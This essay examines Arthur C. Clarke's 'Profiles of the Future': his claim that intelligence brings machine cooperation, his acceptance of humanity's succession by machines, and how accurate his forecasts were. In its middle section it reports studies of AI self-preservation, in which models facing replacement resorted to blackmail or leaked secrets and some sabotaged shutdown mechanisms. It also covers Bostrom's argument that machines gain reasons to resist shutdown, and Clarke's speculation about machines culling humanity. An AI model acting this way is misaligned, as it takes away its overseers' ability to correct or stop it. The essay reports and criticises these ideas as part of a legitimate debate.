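In September 1964, Clarke predicted superintelligence on the BBC programme *Horizon*, in a recording that the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Any Sufficiently Advanced Intelligence* (2023) discusses. He said that machines would completely out-think their makers, and that people should consider it a privilege to be stepping stones to higher things. He was repeating his argument that people should not regret being succeeded by machines, and he showed no sign of doubt.

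Clarke is more uneasy in his 1968 *Playboy* essay. He quotes Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as humans and then stop. Minsky left open whether people could keep control of them, "assuming that we would want to", a phrase Clarke calls ominous. Clarke also quotes Good's remark that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, and that fire once helped keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replies that this time humans may be the other animals, "and look what's happened to them".

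Clarke then asks what the optimum human population would be in a world run by machines. He notes that one possible answer is zero, a trivial solution in the mathematical sense. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had told him that there was no point in the world holding more people than one person could get to know, which Clarke takes to mean between 10,000 and 100,000. Clarke himself allows for a million.

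There were about 3.5 billion people in 1968. If every couple had one child, the population would halve each generation and fall to a million in about twelve generations, or 300 years, without anyone having to die early. But Clarke also mentions a faster method. If the machines decided that more than a million humans was an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150. He hopes that this won't be necessary. He is partly joking, but he concedes that machines could kill nearly everyone without hating anybody.

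Clarke prefers a gentler future in which humans become rare and mostly nomadic, much of the land returns to wilderness, and the machines work under the sea or in orbit on projects of their own that humans can't understand. He compares these humans to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who reject much of modern technology and prosper inside a society that has it. He thinks this arrangement could remain stable for many centuries.

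The Amish do well partly because the larger society chooses to let them, which makes the comparison less comforting than it looks. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court exempted their children from compulsory high school. The larger society could have refused such tolerance, and machines could refuse it to humans. Prospect's *Lock up your laptops* argues from ecology that species in different niches can live side by side, but when two compete for the same niche, one usually ousts the other. Clarke suggests that the machines might eventually leave for the galaxy, which would give them a different niche, but until then they would need land and energy on the same planet as humans.

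The essay ends with the thought that humanity's role may be to create God, after which it will be "time to play". The Mormon Transhumanist Association draws a similar idea from Clarke's third law, proposing that any sufficiently advanced intelligence is indistinguishable from God. But a being with godlike powers could still be very bad, so this doesn't help us decide whether to fear it.

The same year, Clarke published his novel *2001*, in which the computer HAL kills one astronaut and tries to kill another, as Smithsonian magazine recounts. HAL's trouble begins with guilt at hiding the mission's true purpose from the crew. That is closer to Wiener's worry about badly chosen purposes than to the jungle aggression of the comic-strip villains Clarke had mocked.

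Clarke went further in a talk at Caltech about the year 2001. The talk must date from 1970, since he says that the Early Bird satellite, launched in 1965, is five years old. He said that either contact with intelligent extraterrestrials or the arrival of ultraintelligent machines would make any discussion of the future meaningless. He expected the machines by about 2001, and once either event happened, "all bets are off". This is hard to reconcile with the book. If nobody can say anything useful about the world after ultraintelligent machines, Clarke couldn't know that there was nothing to fear from them. Yet he left the reassurance in the 1999 edition.

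### Does intelligence make machines cooperative?

The main modern objection to Clarke's law is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding ways to reach a goal, which doesn't determine what the goal is. A machine could therefore understand people perfectly and still care only about bottles. Bostrom also argues that most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down, since it can achieve more that way. A machine could then come into conflict with humans without having any aggressive instincts.

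If the thesis is true, Clarke's sentence isn't a law. He could still be right about what usually happens, because the thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how common they are.

Clarke had a decent case. He was right that nobody bred machines to fight over food and mates, and that many fictional robots behave like angry humans for no good reason. Intelligence also seems to help people cooperate, at least in some conditions. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had groups play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gains by cheating once but both players gain more by cooperating over many rounds. Cooperation began at similar levels in all the groups, then rose in those that had scored higher on an intelligence test and fell in the others.

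However, those players were roughly equal and needed each other. Clarke's machines would be far ahead of humans and would eventually need nothing from them, so the incentive to cooperate would be weakest in the very situation he was trying to make less frightening.

Today's AI systems also break Clarke's assumption that machines would lack the aggression humans inherited from the jungle. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can pick up aggression from it. Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, tested sixteen leading models in simulated companies. When a model faced replacement or a conflict with its assigned goal, it sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. Directly telling models not to do these things made the behavior less common but didn't eliminate it. Palisade Research found in the same year that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism,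 occasionally even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

The experimenters had designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, and the models may simply have been pursuing a task too persistently. Clarke could also point out that AI systems do what people ask most of the time. But these were among the most capable models of their day, so the law implies they should have been among the most cooperative.

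### Is being replaced a loss?

The no-regret argument seems weaker to me than it sounds, or at any rate incomplete.

Clarke's premise is a reason to accept that humanity will end someday, but when and how it ends still matter. People mourn the dead even though everyone dies, and a doctor who let a patient die at thirty couldn't excuse it by saying that nobody lives for ever. Humanity could shrink to a million people through a slow decline in births over 300 years, or through a programme of euthanasia that killed billions.

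Nietzsche's rope gives a stronger reason for optimism, because it suggests that something better lies on the other side. Whether it would be better depends on the machines. Much of what people value might continue if they have experiences and care about things worth caring about, but it might all stop if they feel nothing. Clarke sided with the machines. A character in his 1982 novel *2010* says, in a passage Arsov quotes, that it makes no fundamental difference whether a being is based on carbon or silicon, and that each deserves appropriate respect. But that principle protects humans as much as machines, so it can't justify replacing one with the other.

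Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later gave the argument a more appealing form. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he still described computers as much stupider than people in most areas. In *Mind Children* (1988), he presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would eventually seek their own fortunes while their aged parents faded away. Parents generally hope their children will outlive them, but they don't usually expect them to replace everyone else's children. The Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* introduced another of Moravec's books on the subject with a reference to HAL, but a journalist's comparison doesn't show that Moravec got the idea from Clarke.

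Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, defended succession in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no unified view about how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable. In his view, people can choose whether to regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

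Someone could accept every step of this argument and still think the result terrible, since many inevitable things are bad. It is also doubtful whether the result is inevitable. Disagreement makes it harder to stop AI development, but governments that disagree about most things have still limited nuclear testing and banned ozone-destroying chemicals.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that the view appeals to people because it relieves the pain of believing that AI progress may end humanity, by making that outcome seem noble or inevitable. This may be true of some people who build AI, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. It also fits Clarke rather badly, since he built no computers and seemed to enjoy the prospect long before it was close.

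Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more direct objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect that superintelligent machines built with current methods would have strange goals that nobody chose, and would create a future containing little that humans would recognise as worthwhile. If they are right, the successors wouldn't be worth the sacrifice even by Clarke's standards. Their forecast may be too confident, but the no-regret argument depends on having some reason to expect good successors, and Clarke's only reason is his law that intelligence brings cooperation.

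## How accurate were the book's forecasts?

Readers can now check many of the book's forecasts, though not yet whether machines would make good successors to humanity. The Chart of the Future gives dates, and some chapters describe inventions in enough detail to judge whether Clarke was right.

### What was on the chart?

The available lists of chart entries are second-hand and differ slightly. The longest comes from tinerj, a member of an internet forum for pilots, who copied out fifteen entries without naming the edition. Radford (2011), in *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C Clarke review*, used the 1999 edition, having thrown away his old copy. Time's *Science Fiction*, a magazine profile from about 1968, has only three dates, but these almost certainly come from the original chart, because Clarke first revised the book in 1973.

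Sources disagree most clearly on the date of the "global library", which Radford gives as 2000, the New World Encyclopedia's *Arthur C. Clarke* as 2005 and tinerj as 2010. Perhaps the chart marks only every tenth year, and readers round the entries between marks differently. The dates below could therefore be off by about a decade.

| Entry | Clarke's date | Source of the date | Outcome by December 2026 |
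|---|---|---|---|
| Translating machines | 1970 | tinerj, Radford | A crude Russian system in 1970; free translation on the web from 1997 |
| Planetary landings | 1980 | tinerj, Radford | Right for probes, wrong for people |
| Personal radio | 1990 | tinerj | Right: handheld phones went on sale in the early 1980s |
| Fusion power | 1990 | tinerj, Radford | Wrong: no commercial fusion power station yet |
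| Gravity waves | 1990 | tinerj | Late: first direct detection in 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2000 | tinerj | Late, on most readings |
| Settlements on other planets | 2000 | Radford | Wrong |
| Global library | 2000, 2005 or 2010 | Radford, New World Encyclopedia, tinerj | Broadly right, through the web |
| Interstellar probes | 2020 | tinerj | Voyager 1 reached interstellar space in 2012, but it isn't heading for any particular star |
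| Bioengineering | 2020 | tinerj | Early: engineered bacteria in 1973 |
| Control of heredity | 2030 | tinerj | Partly here: first gene-edited babies in 2018 |
| Artificial life | 2060 | Time | Not due; a bacterium with a synthetic genome in 2010 |
| Machine intelligence exceeds ours | 2080 | tinerj | Not due; depends on the meaning of "exceeds" |
| Immortality | 2090 | Time | Not due; the oldest verified age is 122 |

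Tinerj thought that most of the fifteen forecasts had come true, but Radford marked all the entries for 1970 as wrong, including efficient electrical storage and a key to the languages of whales and dolphins.

Entries this short can be judged in different ways. Radford takes "planetary landings" to mean people walking on Mars and Venus, which has never happened. If probes count, the Soviet Union landed one on Venus in 1970 and the Americans landed two on Mars in 1976. "Robots", which tinerj lists for 2020, is even more ambiguous, since an industrial robot was already in use at a General Motors plant in 1961. The translation entry is also unclear. The machine chapter describes computers as already able to translate, so Clarke presumably expected them to do it well by 1970. The US Air Force did adopt a Russian translation system that year, but its output was easy to tell from a human's.

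Hardly any of these ideas were new in 1962. IBM and Georgetown University had demonstrated machine translation in 1954. The physicist Homi Bhabha had told a Geneva conference in 1955 to expect controlled fusion within two decades. Einstein had predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and the term "artificial intelligence" had been in use since 1956. H. G. Wells had published a book called *World Brain* in 1938, and "world brain" is the entry for 2100 in tinerj's list. In 1945 even Vannevar Bush, whom Clarke blames for the greatest Failure of Nerve in history, had described a desk that would store a personal library and link its pages. Clarke mainly added the dates to the chart, although he had said he wasn't concerned with dates.

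### Telephones, hovercraft and trains

The chapters are easier to assess. The best evidence of what Clarke thought in 1962 comes from "Voices from the Sky", on communications, and "Riding on Air", on hovercraft. He reprinted both in 1999 with only minor corrections and excused his errors in postscripts, which Arsov quotes.

"Voices from the Sky" forecasts that everyone would carry a radio telephone no more inconvenient than a wristwatch and could dial anyone on Earth, even in mid-ocean or the Sahara. The device could include a position-finder, so that nobody need get lost, and a button for calling help. Executives would live where they pleased and run their firms by keyboard from home, with their records stored in vast memory banks on cheap land, such as the Arizona desert or the Mongolian steppes. Surgeons would operate on patients on the other side of the world.

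This forecast was impressively close. Smartphones find their position by satellite, and some can send an emergency message the same way. In 2001 surgeons in New York remotely removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Phoenix and Inner Mongolia have become centres for storing data. Clarke was too hopeful in thinking his readers' grandchildren would hardly believe that millions once commuted, though Americans have done roughly a quarter of their paid working days at home since the pandemic.

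Clarke didn't claim to have invented these ideas. He calls the pocket telephone an old dream, and the comic-strip detective Dick Tracy had worn a two-way wrist radio since 1946. The US Navy had launched its first successful navigation satellite in 1960. Radford notes that Clarke cites E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" for the idea of people who live apart and meet only by television.

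In 1999, Clarke wrote that "virtually everything in the above chapter has happened, far sooner than I imagined." But he admitted that he hadn't foreseen how fax machines and personal computers would bring these services into the home, and that the paperless office still hadn't arrived.

He marked the chapter generously. Clarke also claimed in it that satellite broadcasting would make all censorship impossible, but China now censors the internet for more than a billion people. He imagined a Soviet television satellite winning over the uncommitted nations of Asia from 1970, which didn't happen either. He was right that daily newspapers were in danger, but he thought glossy monthlies were in little danger. And he expected satellites to carry most of the traffic, but undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents.

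He was much harder on "Riding on Air", which he called a "splendid example of the Perils of Prediction". According to *Profiling the future* (2013), a blog post on old science forecasts, Clarke predicted in the first edition that hovercraft would soon become a prominent form of land transport. The idea was plausible because the first full-sized hovercraft, the SR.N1, had flown three years earlier. The post attributes the failure to non-technical obstacles, especially vested interests in other transport.

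Clarke's postscript suggests a simpler explanation for the hovercraft's limited success. He had imported a four-seater called a Hover Hawk into Sri Lanka and found it fun to drive, but only in large open spaces. It steered by rudders and had poor sideways control, and over water its spray could hide the view. On his last trip, along a wide beach, a small pile of brushwood tore the rubber skirt that held in the air, and he gave the machine to a university engineering department. Hovercraft were also noisy and used a lot of fuel. Because they float, they have no grip on the road and can't brake or corner like a car, and removing the vested interests wouldn't have changed that. Hovercraft did find some use as tourist ferries and very large military craft.

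Clarke did better with self-driving cars. He predicted that cars would drive themselves and that driving on a public highway might become a serious offence. This wording is from the 1999 edition, which is weaker evidence because he had revised the chapter on transport, but Arsov notes no change to this forecast. General Motors and the electronics company RCA had tested cars guided by cables in the road during the 1950s. Clarke also expected an automatic highway, which he said would be fabulously expensive to build. Instead, the car now carries the sensors and the computer, and Waymo has sold driverless rides on ordinary streets since 2020. Clarke declined to give a date for any of this, so the timing of his forecasts can't be judged.

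Clarke also thought cars would go electric once someone made a battery at least ten times better. Lithium-ion cells store roughly seven times as much energy per kilogram as lead-acid batteries, and that turned out to be enough.

In the same chapter, Clarke says that the railway age is coming to an end. Japan opened the first high-speed line in October 1964, two years after the book came out, and China has since built more than 45,000 kilometres of high-speed line. Clarke seems to have generalised from American passenger trains, which were in decline. He also says that Australia has virtually bypassed the railway age, but some of the heaviest trains in the world now haul its iron ore. Strangely, the passage was still in the book in 1999, when Japan's bullet trains had been running for 35 years.

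Clarke's forecasts about space were sometimes too cautious and sometimes too optimistic. In 1999 he wrote that he had never expected to see the Moon landings or the exploration of the planets in his lifetime, and the long abandonment of the Moon then surprised him too. Radford reports that in 1962 Clarke was "fairly certain" of finding some form of vegetation on Mars and expected to know the truth within 10 or 20 years. The Viking landers arrived 14 years later, within the time he expected, but detected no clear sign of life, so he was apparently wrong about the vegetation.

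### Marking hundreds of predictions

A fairer test than picking examples, which can make Clarke look good or bad, would be to collect his predictions without knowing which succeeded and then score them all. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports an attempt at something like this by Arb Research, which scored predictions from the non-fiction of Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. It covers far more than *Profiles of the Future*, so it measures Clarke's accuracy as a forecaster more than the book's.

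In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky says he commissioned the study because people doubted whether anyone could forecast the long-term effects of AI. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He chose the three writers because people admired them for their fiction rather than their accuracy. The study left out their fiction.

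Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Its researchers searched the files with pattern-matching software and by hand, and worked with contractors to score the hundreds of predictions they found, all in about eight weeks. The scorers marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. These are Karnofsky's totals for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, with "difficult" meaning a rating of 4 or 5:

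| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, ignoring ambiguous | Difficult: correct to incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 to 11 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 to 10 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 to 16 |

Clarke's score would fall to 40 per cent if every ambiguous prediction counted as a miss and rise to 54 per cent if they all counted as hits.

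Leech concluded that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov and thought Heinlein's record was really bad. He found Clarke hard to judge, because so many of his predictions were about the details of rocketry and a lot of the correct ones amounted to saying that progress wouldn't be too exciting. In 1950, for instance, Clarke predicted that the first spacecraft to survey the planets would stay in orbit and might carry no crew. One of his failed forecasts, from 1960, was that huge fusion-powered factories would extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century.

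Clarke got 14 difficult predictions right and 10 wrong, compared with 115 right and 138 wrong among all the others. This looks like his best result, but it is suspicious that he did better on the harder predictions. Hindsight may have led the scorers to rate predictions as more difficult because they came true. They knew the outcomes, and Arb describes its top grade as "prescient", a word that only fits successful predictions. But they didn't reserve the difficult rating for successes, since Heinlein had sixteen difficult predictions that failed. The numbers are also small enough that if the scorers had counted four of Clarke's correct difficult predictions as wrong, he would have had 10 right and 14 wrong.

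Karnofsky disagreed with one of the difficulty ratings. In 1964 Clarke had said that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth, even without knowing their location. The scorers lowered this prediction to a 3, but Karnofsky thought it more impressive than any prediction still rated 4.

Deciding whether a prediction came true can be just as hard. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that a giant radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft across a continent. The published data listed this as correct. When a reader objected, the data collector agreed to call it ambiguous, but the reader still thought it was clearly wrong. Strict and lenient markers can reach very different results. Claimed success rates for the same list of predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil range from 7 to 86 per cent.

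Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for a good score. Clarke's 47 per cent isn't comparable to the result of tossing a coin, because he also had to think of the developments he predicted, such as the satellite telephone. Scores also depend on the kind of predictions made, and could range from nearly 100 per cent for someone who predicted only dull things to close to zero for someone who predicted only wonders. Judging whether Clarke had unusual foresight would require knowing what other informed people expected at the time on the same questions, and Arb didn't collect that. There may also be some selection, because science fiction writers whose futures dated badly were perhaps less likely to stay famous. The study is therefore decent evidence that Clarke wasn't guessing wildly, but much weaker evidence that he knew better than his contemporaries.

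### Has machine intelligence exceeded ours?

The chart put artificial intelligence at 2000 and machines more intelligent than humans at 2080. The later date is hard to reconcile with the machine chapter, where Clarke, at least in the 1999 text, thinks it may happen very soon. He also gave other dates elsewhere, so he can't take credit for whichever turns out to be closest. In his Caltech talk of about 1970, he expected ultraintelligent machines by about 2001. A later timeline, *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*, puts a second, nonbiological intelligent species on Earth just before 2021.

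If the entry for 2000 means a field of research, that field already existed when he wrote it. If it means a machine like HAL, Clarke acknowledged the error in his 1999 postscript, where he said that building such a computer had proved far more difficult than any of the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had imagined. While working on the script in the 1960s, he had thought even 1992 a reasonable date for HAL. In 1999 researchers were still working on lip-reading, a skill of HAL's that he had once thought somewhat improbable. Clarke was about twenty years too early. In 2016 a system from Oxford and Google DeepMind beat a professional lip-reader on clips from BBC television, and fluent conversation with a computer became ordinary after ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

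Judging the 2080 entry is harder, because two results from November 2026 seem to point in opposite directions.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

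Three days earlier, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) had published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

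These results conflict only if "exceeds" has a single meaning. If it means beating the best humans at something that takes great intelligence, machines did so in chess in 1997 and, with Alpöge's guidance, in mathematics in 2026. If it means being ultraintelligent in Good's sense, Epoch's test rules out today's models, because it shows that people are still better at one ordinary intellectual activity. Clarke may have meant something in between, such as being more intelligent than a typical person. Epoch's result doesn't settle whether models have reached that level, because most people couldn't meet the standard for its employees either.

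Clarke didn't specify in the chart which of these he meant. On the looser readings, the machines have arrived more than fifty years early, and even on Good's definition, 2080 now looks too late. In 1962 that date must have looked wildly optimistic to most people. Still, many physicists in the 1950s thought fusion power was about twenty years away.
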